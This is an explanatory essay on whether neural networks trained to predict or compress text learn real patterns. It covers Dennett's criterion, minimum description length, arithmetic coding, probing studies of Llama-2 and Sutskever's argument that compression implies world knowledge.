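# Whether neural networks trained to compress learn real patterns

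## Patterns, compression and what a trained network stores

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Engineers build it by adjusting billions of numbers until those probabilities fit an enormous collection of documents. Researchers disagree about what the finished network contains. Some hold that a good enough predictor has to learn regularities of the world its documents describe, since those regularities make the documents predictable. Others hold that it learns whatever its data and design make easy to learn, and that some of the order researchers find inside it comes from the tools they use to study it. The dispute draws on the idea from information theory that a regularity in data is something that lets one describe the data more briefly.

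A case from geography shows what is at stake. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, worked with Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta had trained to predict text. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models, among them Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. They recorded the numbers each name produced inside the network and fitted a linear formula that turned those numbers into a latitude and a longitude. Then they tried the formula on places they had kept out of the fitting. For the largest model it accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates, enough to draw a recognisable map of the world. (Within New York City the figure was only 36%.)

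The network may contain a map of the Earth, a summary of which place names writers mention together, or a set of country labels that the fitted formula spread out into a map. We need to know what a pattern is before we can choose between these.

### Dennett's criterion

The definition of a real pattern used here comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett thought that beliefs are patterns in what people do. This was a middle position, since many philosophers thought that beliefs either were identifiable things in the brain or did not exist. He therefore needed an account of when a pattern is real, and he began with patterns of dots.

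Each of the six figures in Dennett's "Real Patterns", which he calls frames, has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black squares, a pattern he calls bar code. A computer then added random noise, more to some frames than to others. The squares are nearly perfect in frame D, still visible in A and C at 25% noise, and gone in F, although the same program printed it.

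Any frame can be sent down a wire as a bit map, with one bit for each of its 900 dots. Frame D can be sent in fewer bits by stating the rule ("ten black, ten white, and so on") and listing the dots that break it. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so listing nine stray dots takes about 90 bits on top of the rule. The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 exceptions takes 2,250 bits, which is more than the bit map. A code that exploits the fact that exceptions are the minority can still send the frame in roughly 730 bits. For frame F, the rule saves nothing, and stating it makes the message slightly longer.

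Dennett generalises from this that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If the bits of frame B were rewritten as hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone would suspect a pattern, but the short description would still exist. Dennett adds that giving each frame a name and sending just the letter "F" saves nothing, because a naming system that covers every possible 900-dot frame needs names up to 900 bits long.

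His other example is a moving pattern in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised. The game runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is, if exactly three are on, it turns on or stays on, and otherwise it is off. Under this rule, an arrangement of five "on" cells called the glider reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal.

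A grid of 100 by 100 cells contains a single glider near the top left corner, heading down and to the right. Recording every cell takes 10,000 bits a tick, or two million bits over 200 ticks. A receiver who knows the rule needs only the first grid and can compute the rest, but this requires two million cell updates. If the receiver also knows what a glider is, its position, heading and current shape can be sent in about 18 bits, and its position 200 ticks later can be found by adding 50 to each coordinate. Listing the five live cells instead would take about 70 bits, and the receiver would still have to do all the updating. Describing the glider as an object therefore saves both bits and calculation, but the prediction fails if debris hits the glider.

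After a few steps, a glider has no cells in common with its earlier self, as Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up*, and it persists only as a structure. Dennett answers doubts about whether such objects are real by pointing to how much recognising them helps an observer predict. A Life grid could in principle hold a computer that plays chess, in a pattern of about ten trillion cells, and an observer who recognised it could predict its future by asking what a good move would be. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, makes this usefulness part of the definition, so that a pattern is real when theories that include it explain and predict well.

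The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross add that a real pattern must support predictions about new cases. A run of ten heads lets us shorten the record of a finished series of coin tosses a little, but it doesn't help predict the next toss.

### Bits for the model, bits for the data

The code length of data is the number of bits it takes to transmit the data under an agreed scheme. Dennett took his notion of randomness from algorithmic information theory, where the scheme is a general-purpose programming language. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts.

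In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third is irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s. This imbalance is a statistical regularity that reduces the shortest description to roughly 7,200 bits.

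A counting argument shows why a sequence of coin tosses can rarely be compressed much. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of length n can be shortened by more than k bits, which for k = 10 is fewer than one in a thousand. Compressible data are therefore rare, which is why compressing a dataset counts as finding something out about it.

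Kolmogorov complexity (K) has two practical drawbacks. Changing the programming language can shift K by up to a constant, which matters for short strings but is negligible for long ones. Worse, no program can compute K for every string. A compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound, but in general nobody can tell how far the true value is below it.

Statisticians therefore use a tamer version, the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen developed. They fix a limited set of hypotheses and choose the hypothesis H that minimises

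L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data with its help. Consider this string of 32 bits:

0001 0001 0001 0101 0001 0001 0001 0001

Sending the string literally takes 32 bits. The sender and receiver could instead agree on a format: five bits for the length of a repeating block, then the block itself, then five bits for the number of exceptions and five bits for the position of each exception.

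| Hypothesis | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat "0" | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Repeat "0001" | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Use the whole string as one block | 37 | 5 | 42 |

The middle hypothesis compresses the data best. Its first part describes the regularity, and its second part records the accidental exception, a stray 1 in the fourth group. The bits used to describe the model must be counted because, as the bottom row shows, a hypothesis that memorises the data fits them perfectly without compressing them.

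Most hypotheses of interest give probabilities instead of exact rules. The code length for the data is then −log₂ P(D|H), so an outcome to which the hypothesis gave a probability of one in eight takes three bits. There is no equally natural choice of code for L(H), and Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a long one under another. This problem is acute for neural networks, because a code for a network's adjustable numbers has to round them to some precision, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision itself alters the trade-off. A prequential code avoids the problem by transmitting the data item by item with a model that keeps learning, so it never has to send those numbers.

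### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. The calculation turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which transforms it and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. In the Llama-2 models, each layer's list has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers per token, depending on the model.

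Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a score called the loss. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the network gave to each token that came next. (Programmers usually take natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) A token given a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token given one in eight takes three. An algorithm calculates which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this over the training text, which was about two trillion tokens for Llama-2. The loss is the second term of the MDL sum divided by the number of tokens, so lowering it shortens the code for the text.

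Nothing in this procedure tells anyone what the activations mean. Researchers look for features, meaning directions or other structures in the activations that stand for some property of the input. A latitude feature, for instance, would be a weighted sum of activations that rises the further north a place lies. To find one they often use a probe, a small model trained to read the property off the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear formula was a probe. With the activations in a matrix A and the true coordinates in Y, they chose the coefficients W that minimise

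‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term penalises large coefficients. A more flexible, nonlinear probe raised the score of 0.911 only to 0.926, so nearly all the recoverable information already lay in linear form.

But a probe is itself trained, so it may supply some of the structure it seems to find. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a network that has one yes-or-no feature for each country but no information about where countries are. A probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country label and put every town at the centre of its country. This would produce a coarse world map, even though the locations came from the probe and not the network. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by fitting probes with one whole country left out at a time. The largest model's error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to place the missing countries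 in the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has spatial features of its own, and they concede that a hierarchy of region labels could produce something similar.

Many rules fit any finite set of observations. A smooth curve can follow ten points on a graph while missing most of them slightly, whereas a ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten but swing wildly between them. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. In a two-part code, this bias comes from L(H). *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) observes that the choice of prior over a network's weights determines which weights have short descriptions, and therefore the bias of the whole objective.

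The format of a language model's input can also affect how well it generalises to new places. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on descriptions of neighbourhoods from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Some versions received each location as coordinates written out in text, and others received it as a continuous encoding that preserves spatial relationships. The listings and underlying models were the same. Written coordinates gave the best recall of places in the training data, while the continuous encoding gave better descriptions of regions withheld from training.

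### Dataset, world and network

Describing a network as "learning a real pattern" conflates three questions: whether the pattern is in the dataset, whether it is in the world, and whether the network represents it or merely behaves as if it did.

Much of the map's geography is already present in the dataset, in which words occur near each other. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the exercise with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word appears near in a body of text. No network processes the place name. On Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places, these vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how this geography gets into the vectors. If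 the chance that two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name, in space or in time, then simple word-vector models must arrange those words along regular curves, from which a linear probe can read off the coordinates.

A pattern in a dataset may not be a pattern in the world. Gurnee and Tegmark took their list of places from English Wikipedia and noticed that it had many more railway stations for the United Kingdom than for any other country. That regularity is real by Dennett's criterion because it shortens a description of the list, but it would mislead anyone who took it for a fact about the world's railways. In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Tyler Millhouse, co-editor of a 2026 volume on Dennett's idea, explains that information theory gives criteria for patterns in data and that Dennett adapts them to patterns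 in the world.

Whether the adaptation works is contested. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that data can be split into pattern and noise in endless ways, and that no available test picks out the splits that correspond to something in the world. For example, one set of sea-level measurements contains a huge bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and small local differences from tides and currents. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all are. Ladyman answers that scientists accept an object when independent kinds of measurement agree on it, rather than relying on one dataset. The Earth's geography easily meets this standard, because surveys and satellites confirm it independently of Wikipedia.

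The word-vector result is weaker evidence against the claim that networks learn real patterns in the world than it first appears. Words for neighbouring places appear in similar contexts largely because the places are close together and share languages, weather and history. Karkada and colleagues found a sign of such a common cause in the names of months. When they deleted every sentence containing two month names, the vectors for the months still formed a circle, because many other words vary with the season and carry the same information.

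Barenholtz's comparison does cast doubt on the claim about representation. Llama-2 beat the word vectors mostly by assigning places to the right country, and every method he tried ordered places poorly within countries. A network could sort places well by country using either a map or a rich stock of associations.

Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a network stores either. A network that correctly answers which of two cities lies further north may compare their latitudes or may have stored the comparison. Dennett thought a system's behaviour could fit a rule without the system containing a copy of it, just as a bird's wing doesn't contain the principles of aerodynamics. A probe can also read out information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a single neuron in the smallest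 Llama-2 model. The neuron's activity tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator followed by the words "was written in 19", held the neuron at a series of values, and saw the predicted decade change. This is evidence that the model uses the date information, which a probe alone can't provide.

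## Why predicting well and compressing well are the same task

Both sides of the dispute accept that any program assigning probabilities to the next symbol in a file can also compress the file, and that better probabilities produce a smaller compressed file. The reverse also holds under a condition that three computer scientists identified in October 2026.

### From probabilities to bits

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, called a codeword. The receiver has to know where a codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A three-bit codeword therefore reserves the one eighth of all bit strings that begin with it, and a codeword of ℓ bits reserves a share of 2^−ℓ. The shares can't add up to more than one, so they behave like probabilities. The average message is shortest when each message's share equals its probability p. Setting 2^−ℓ = p gives ℓ = log₂(1/p),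 the same formula that the cross-entropy loss uses for each symbol.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, stress that the correspondence runs both ways, so that any valid set of code lengths amounts to a set of probabilities. (Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction turns the lengths of computer programs into probabilities in this way.)

A symbol with a probability of 0.9 should take 0.15 bits to encode, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Huffman coding gives every symbol its own codeword, so it uses a full bit for each symbol of a two-letter alphabet, however predictable the symbols are. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

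Suppose the message is three days of weather: sun, sun, rain. The model gives sun and rain equal chances on the first day, and after a sunny day it gives sun a probability of 0.8 and rain 0.2. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each day, she divides the current interval in proportion to that day's probabilities, with sun on the left, and keeps the part for the weather that occurred.

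| Weather | Probability from the model | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 |
| sun | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| sun | 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| rain | 0.2 | 0.32 to 0.4 |

The last interval has width 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is the probability the model assigned to the whole message. The sender needs a binary fraction that stays inside the interval whatever digits follow it. The bits 01011 work, since every binary fraction that begins 0.01011 lies between 0.34375 and 0.375. The receiver runs the same model and repeats the divisions. The number is below 0.5, so the first day was sunny. It is below 0.4, so the second was too, and it is above 0.32, so the third was rainy.

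The ideal length for this message was log₂(1/0.08), or 3.6 bits, and the code used five. Rounding to whole bits happens only once, at the end, so the excess never exceeds two bits, even for a message of a million symbols. The receiver needs an exact copy of the model. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) adds that the sender and receiver must agree on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and on how much earlier text the model is given.

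### The price of a wrong model

A model's probabilities q usually differ from the true ones, p. The average cost per symbol is then the cross-entropy H(p, q), which splits into two parts:

Σ p log₂(1/q) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The first sum on the right is the entropy H(p), the average number of bits needed with a perfect model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), the average number of extra bits needed when using q in place of p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q). Training can't change H(p), so if it lowers the expected loss on fresh data, it must have brought q closer to p.

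In an example file of 1,000 binary symbols, each symbol repeats the one before it 90% of the time. Zeros and ones are equally common, so a program that only counts them still needs 1,000 bits. A model that gives repetition a probability of 70% uses 0.515 bits for each of the 900 repeats and 1.737 bits for each of the 100 changes. A model that gives it the correct probability of 90% uses 0.152 bits for each repeat and 3.322 bits for each change.

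| Probability given to a repeat | Total bits | Bits above the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no model) | 1,000 | 531 |
| 70% | 637 | 168 |
| 90% | 469 | 0 |
| 99% | 677 | 208 |

Overconfidence lengthens the code. The model that gives a repeat a 99% probability needs more bits than the one that gives it 70%, and a model that gave changes zero probability could not encode even one. The repetition is a real pattern by Dennett's criterion as long as describing it takes fewer bits than the 531 it saves.

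Nobody knows the entropy of real text. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip shrinks one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, or 2.58 bits per byte. The best entry in a public contest, which uses neural networks, gets it down to 97 megabytes with the program included, or 0.78 bits per byte. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights needs 0.54 bits per byte on a different and harder collection of text, not counting the size of the model. Some of those 0.54 bits come from real unpredictability in what people write and the rest from regularities that the model missed, but the loss doesn't show how much comes from each.

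### Paying for the model while it learns

The 469 bits in the table leave out the bits needed to tell the receiver that repeats happen 90% of the time. The prequential code accounts for them. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the file, and they agree beforehand on a way to learn from the symbols already sent. After n symbols, r of them repeats, both assign a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) to the next symbol being a repeat.

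The first symbol takes one bit because the formula gives it a probability of one half. The formula's estimate rises to 0.83 after nine repeats in ten symbols, and to 0.90 by the end. The total is about 474 bits, only five more than a model would need if it had the right probability from the start. Alice never sends the probability, because Bob applies the same formula to the symbols he has decoded and his copy of the model continues to match hers.

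To compress data with a neural network, Alice and Bob first agree on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes a batch of data with the current network, Bob decodes it, and both train their copies of the network on it before the next batch. At the end, Bob has the data and the trained network.

If a network trains on each passage only once, the loss at each step is the number of bits Alice would need to send that batch. The area under the loss curve is then the length of the whole message. If we draw a horizontal line at the final loss, the area below it is roughly the number of bits Alice would have needed with the finished network from the start, and the area above it is the extra bits she needed because the network was still learning. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) both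 use the upper area to estimate the description length of the trained model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a quick measure of how much structure a network has learned.

Two networks can therefore reach the same final loss and still differ as compressors, because the one whose loss fell sooner produces a shorter message. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) connects this with simplicity, since a simpler model generalises from fewer examples, so its loss drops early and the area under the loss curve is small. A complete account must also include a description of the learner. Alice and Bob's formula counts only repeats, so the idea of repetition was built into it before the first symbol arrived.

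The area above the line is only a rough guide to what the network contains. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that the message encodes only data, not weights. Poor training settings would slow learning and enlarge the area without adding to what the network contains. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) had argued informally that the message must contain the model, since Bob ends up with the model as well as the data. The newer paper proves a version of this for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. It shows that, on average, there are at least as many extra bits as a suitable code would need for the trained weights.

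### When a rare pattern pays for its storage

A pattern saves more bits as the amount of data grows, but the number of bits needed to store it stays the same. Suppose that the name of a village's river comes up once in ten million tokens, that knowing it saves 20 bits each time, and that storing it takes 10,000 bits. Over a billion tokens, knowing the name saves only 2,000 bits, so a compressor should leave it out. The savings equal the storage size at five billion tokens, and over ten trillion tokens they reach 20 million bits, 2,000 times the storage size.

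This is why, as Grünwald notes, MDL can select more complex models as data accumulate, even though it penalises complexity. It also suggests an order of learning. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), the most efficient compressor of limited size should first learn frequent regularities such as syntax, then common knowledge, then increasingly rare facts.

Ordinary training doesn't count the bits needed to store a pattern, because its loss is only the data term of the MDL sum. Engineers fix the size of the network in advance, so storing one pattern leaves less room for others. A pattern also doesn't have to be a fact about the world to be worth storing. Storing a copyright notice that a million web pages share saves more bits than it takes up, just as storing the fact about the river does.

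### Compressing pictures with a text model

The idea of using neural networks as compressors dates from the 1990s. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) applied it to Chinchilla, a large language model with 70 billion weights, trained on books, web text and computer code. They attached an arithmetic coder to the model and gave it one gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. They compared it with gzip, the image format PNG, the audio format FLAC, and a small network that they had trained on Wikipedia alone. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

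| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, weights included | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla beat PNG at images and FLAC at sound. The paper's abstract gives even better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for sound. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have adapted to each piece as it went along, and its compression improved as the pieces got longer. Training on varied text had produced a general ability to pick up regularities in a sequence. This ability is weaker than knowledge of what photographs look like, and the experiment gives little evidence that the model had learned that. The small network had no such general ability and more than doubled the size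 of the images.

The bottom row includes the model in the message. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, so sending the model with one gigabyte of data makes the message 140 times as long as the data. Delétang and colleagues concluded that a model of this size could make the message shorter than the data only when there are terabytes of data, and that each dataset has a best model size.

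A one-gigabyte test puts a model trained on far more text at a disadvantage, though. The smallest Llama-2 model takes up about 14 gigabytes. It was trained on two trillion tokens, which is about 8 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. Its weights are less than 0.2% of that size.

### Which compressors make good predictors

Delétang and colleagues also did the reverse conversion, using gzip as a predictor. They measured how many bits each possible next byte would add to the compressed file, and weighted a byte that added k bits by 2^−k. Then they used gzip and Chinchilla to fill in the right half of photographs, row by row. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's version was much noisier. If prediction and compression are the same task, it is odd that turning a predictor into a compressor works so much better than the reverse.

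Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) show in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-token predictors correspond to monotone compressors. A compressor is monotone if it preserves dictionary order, so that when one message comes before another, its compressed form does too. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it lays out its intervals in order. Mazor and colleagues prove that a predictor whose expected loss on a whole message is within δ bits of the minimum yields a monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits of it. Conversely, a monotone compressor within δ bits of the minimum yields a predictor that is also within δ bits.

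The second half of the proof begins by feeding random bits to the decompressor. A message with a codeword of ℓ bits comes out with a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, so the decompressor generates messages with suitable probabilities. But prediction also requires calculating what fraction of the random strings produce messages with a given opening, such as "The capital of France is P". If the compressor preserves order, these strings form one block, and binary search quickly finds both ends. Otherwise, they may be scattered among too many strings to count.

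Some optimal compressors can't be turned into efficient predictors. For example, suppose each message consists of 2,000 random-looking bits followed by the 1,000-bit seed from which a known program computed them. The optimal compressor keeps only the seed. A predictor that reads from left to right reaches the 2,000 bits before the seed. If the program is a good pseudorandom generator, no efficient algorithm can tell its output from coin tosses, so an efficient predictor needs nearly 2,000 bits or more where the compressor uses 1,000. This argument assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does nearly all of modern cryptography. Mazor and colleagues show that if they didn't exist, any efficient compressor would give an approximately equally good predictor.

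Another fault of the method used with gzip is that file lengths are whole numbers, so the weights are always powers of two. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the closest available weights are two to one, which wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol. Over a million symbols that is 14,000 bits, whereas arithmetic coding wastes at most two bits on the entire message. Part of the difference between the pictures surely also comes from gzip being a much simpler program than Chinchilla.

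### What code length leaves open

A model that compresses better is often better at other things too. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that how well language models compress text correlates closely with their average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The link is much less reliable when the compressor itself has to do the task.

One such task is sorting texts by topic. If two texts have much in common, compressing them together should take little more room than compressing one of them. With C for compressed length and xy for the two texts joined end to end, the normalized compression distance is

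NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

The survey by Hurwitz and colleagues illustrates this with short strings. If "ababa" and "babab" compress to four bytes each and to five together, their distance is (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. If "abcefg" compresses to five bytes alone and to eight with "ababa", their distance is (8 − 4)/5, or 0.80. To classify a new text, one finds the labelled texts nearest to it and copies their label.

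*Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) compared gzip and two similar programs with RWKV, a language model with 169 million weights. RWKV compressed both news stories and encyclopedia entries to 25% of their size, while gzip compressed them to 79% and 82%. RWKV classified the news stories better than gzip did and the encyclopedia entries worse. On a third collection, of newsgroup posts, it compressed three times as well as gzip and classified about equally well. Each trial used only 100 test texts and the models were small, but two other language models also did better than gzip at classifying news and worse at classifying encyclopedia entries.

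This is probably because language models rarely encounter two unrelated documents joined end to end, so they predict the second one poorly. The results therefore don't contradict the equivalence, which implies good compression only for data like those the model has learned to predict. But they show that compressing one kind of data well doesn't guarantee success at a task that depends on something else.

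In the same experiments, GPT-2 and OPT, two language models of about 120 million weights, compressed the news stories to 25.0% and 24.2% of their original size. Hurwitz and colleagues then replaced the compression distance with the distance between the activations that the texts produced. This improved classification a great deal with OPT but made it worse with GPT-2. Two models that compressed almost equally well therefore had activations that were not equally useful for classification.

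The mathematics doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the probabilities that a model gives to data. Mazor and colleagues treat the model as a black box. A network that compares latitudes saves exactly as many bits as one that has memorised which city lies further north, if both give the same probabilities. The two might differ in how quickly they learned, but the loss curve also measures that difference in bits of data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which uses prequential codes to measure what a network absorbs in training, specifies that it means predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information".

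A model can predict a name because it has stored the name in its weights or because the name appears a few pages earlier in the text. Both may shorten the code by the same amount, so code length doesn't show whether the knowledge is in the weights. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained networks on ten billion tokens of books and varied only how much text the network could see at once. Scores on general-knowledge questions, asked without any supporting text, rose until this window reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. They argue that networks with longer windows could lower their loss by looking things up in the text, so training put less pressure on them to store facts in their weights.

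## The view that good predictors must find the world's patterns

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it released GPT-4, is the best-known defender of the claim that a network can't compress text really well without learning about the things the text describes. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A low loss is a short code.
2. Training comes near the shortest description of the data that is available to the network.
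3. The regularities of a large and varied dataset are mostly regularities of the world.
4. The network holds these regularities as identifiable internal structure.

If all four premises are true, the features inside a large language model are real patterns by Dennett's criterion, and they are patterns in the world as well as in the documents. The mathematics of coding guarantees only the first premise. For example, a network might compress very well by exploiting writers' habits, or it might learn geography in a form too tangled for anyone to find.

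Sutskever expressed the third premise by calling text "a projection of the world" in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that to compress the correlations between words well, a network has to represent the process that produced them. His example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. A reader has to have followed the clues to predict the name.

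In this example, identifying the murderer barely lowers the total loss. With ten equally likely suspects, the loss on the name is 3.3 bits. If the model instead assigns 90% probability to the right suspect, the loss is 0.15 bits, so solving the murder lowers it by about three bits. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and the model needs three bits for each, that is one part in 100,000 of the total. Sutskever thinks a network gains a more detailed picture of the world as its predictions become more accurate. On that view, the last small improvements in the loss may matter most, because the easy gains from spelling and grammar come first.

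### Two files and one compressor

Sutskever gave the argument a more mathematical form in *An Observation on Generalization* (2023), a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He began with a theorem about learning from labelled examples. If a model fits its examples well and has fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples, it will also do well on new examples from the same source. He was puzzled that no such theorem covers a network that learns to predict unlabelled text and then turns out to be good at other tasks.

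His answer was to imagine compressing two files together, as in the normalized compression distance. X is a large unlabelled file, and Y contains the task one cares about. If a good compressor saves space by compressing them together, the saving comes from structure the files share. In one of his examples, X is ordinary English and Y is other English text encrypted with a substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for a different one. A program like gzip, which looks for repeated strings, will find few that occur in both files. But a compressor that had learned English from X could work out the key. It could then encode Y in as few bits as plain English, plus about 88 bits to specify which of the 26! possible keys was used.

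The ideal compressor would shrink X to its Kolmogorov complexity, K(X). For any other compressor C, which shrinks X to C(X) bits,

K(X) ≤ C(X) + (length of the program for C) + a constant,

because one way to print X is to run C's decompressor on the compressed file. Someone who used the shortest program would therefore have nothing to regret, since no rival could have got much more out of the unlabelled data. But K is uncomputable, so Sutskever turned to an analogy. A neural network is a small computer whose program is its weights, training is a search through such programs, and a larger network has more of them to choose from. So larger networks should come closer to the ideal compressor. He said himself that this explains what networks do "if you squint hard enough".

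The analogy gives a reason to expect the second premise, but it doesn't show that the search ends near a short program. A listener's post, *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, records an audience objection that the order of the data makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity but affects what a network learns.

Sutskever conceded that one can explain the behaviour of GPT models without mentioning compression, so he looked for support in experiments on images. In 2020 OpenAI had trained networks to predict images pixel by pixel, the way language models predict text. The more accurately a network predicted pixels, the better a linear probe could identify what an image showed from the network's activations. The method reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and came close to matching the best methods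 of the time on the harder ImageNet collection. Sutskever added that his theory doesn't explain why a linear probe should work, so the fourth premise rests on experiments.

### The sentiment neuron

The experiment that first persuaded OpenAI's researchers used product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units to predict each next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, a total of 38 billion bytes. They gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), training took a month on four graphics processors at 12,500 characters a second, enough for roughly one pass through the data.

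Radford and his co-authors then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 91.8%, against a previous best of 90.2%, and matched earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples. A single unit carried almost all the information about sentiment. When the researchers fixed that unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the reviews were favourable or hostile, respectively.

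Tracking sentiment shortens the code because a customer's opinion is a fact about the world that causes many of the words in a review, and representing it once takes fewer bits than predicting each word separately. Suppose a review has ten places where the writer chooses between a kind word and an unkind one. Satisfied customers pick the kind word 90% of the time, dissatisfied customers pick it 10% of the time, and the two groups are equally common. A model that doesn't track sentiment uses ten bits to encode these choices. If the sentiment is given, the choices take 4.7 bits, and inferring it from the review adds at most one more. The saving is over four bits per review, or about 350 million bits over the whole dataset.

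Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest re-examined the network in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They found that removing the sentiment neuron made little difference to a classifier and sometimes improved it, and that 100 units picked at random did better than the neuron. This undermines the idea that the network keeps sentiment in one place, but not the idea that it learned sentiment, since 100 random units could hardly do so well unless the information were spread widely. The result is a reason for caution about the fourth premise, because the structure researchers find most easily may be only part of what the network uses. The reviews were a favourable case for the third premise, since Radford and colleagues chose them to resemble the task.

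### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Sutskever's ideal compressor has a counterpart among predictors. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by consulting every program that could have produced it, and giving short programs more say. A program p of ℓ(p) bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ(p). The weight of a string x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

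The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then M(x0)/M(x), scaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where x0 is x followed by a 0.

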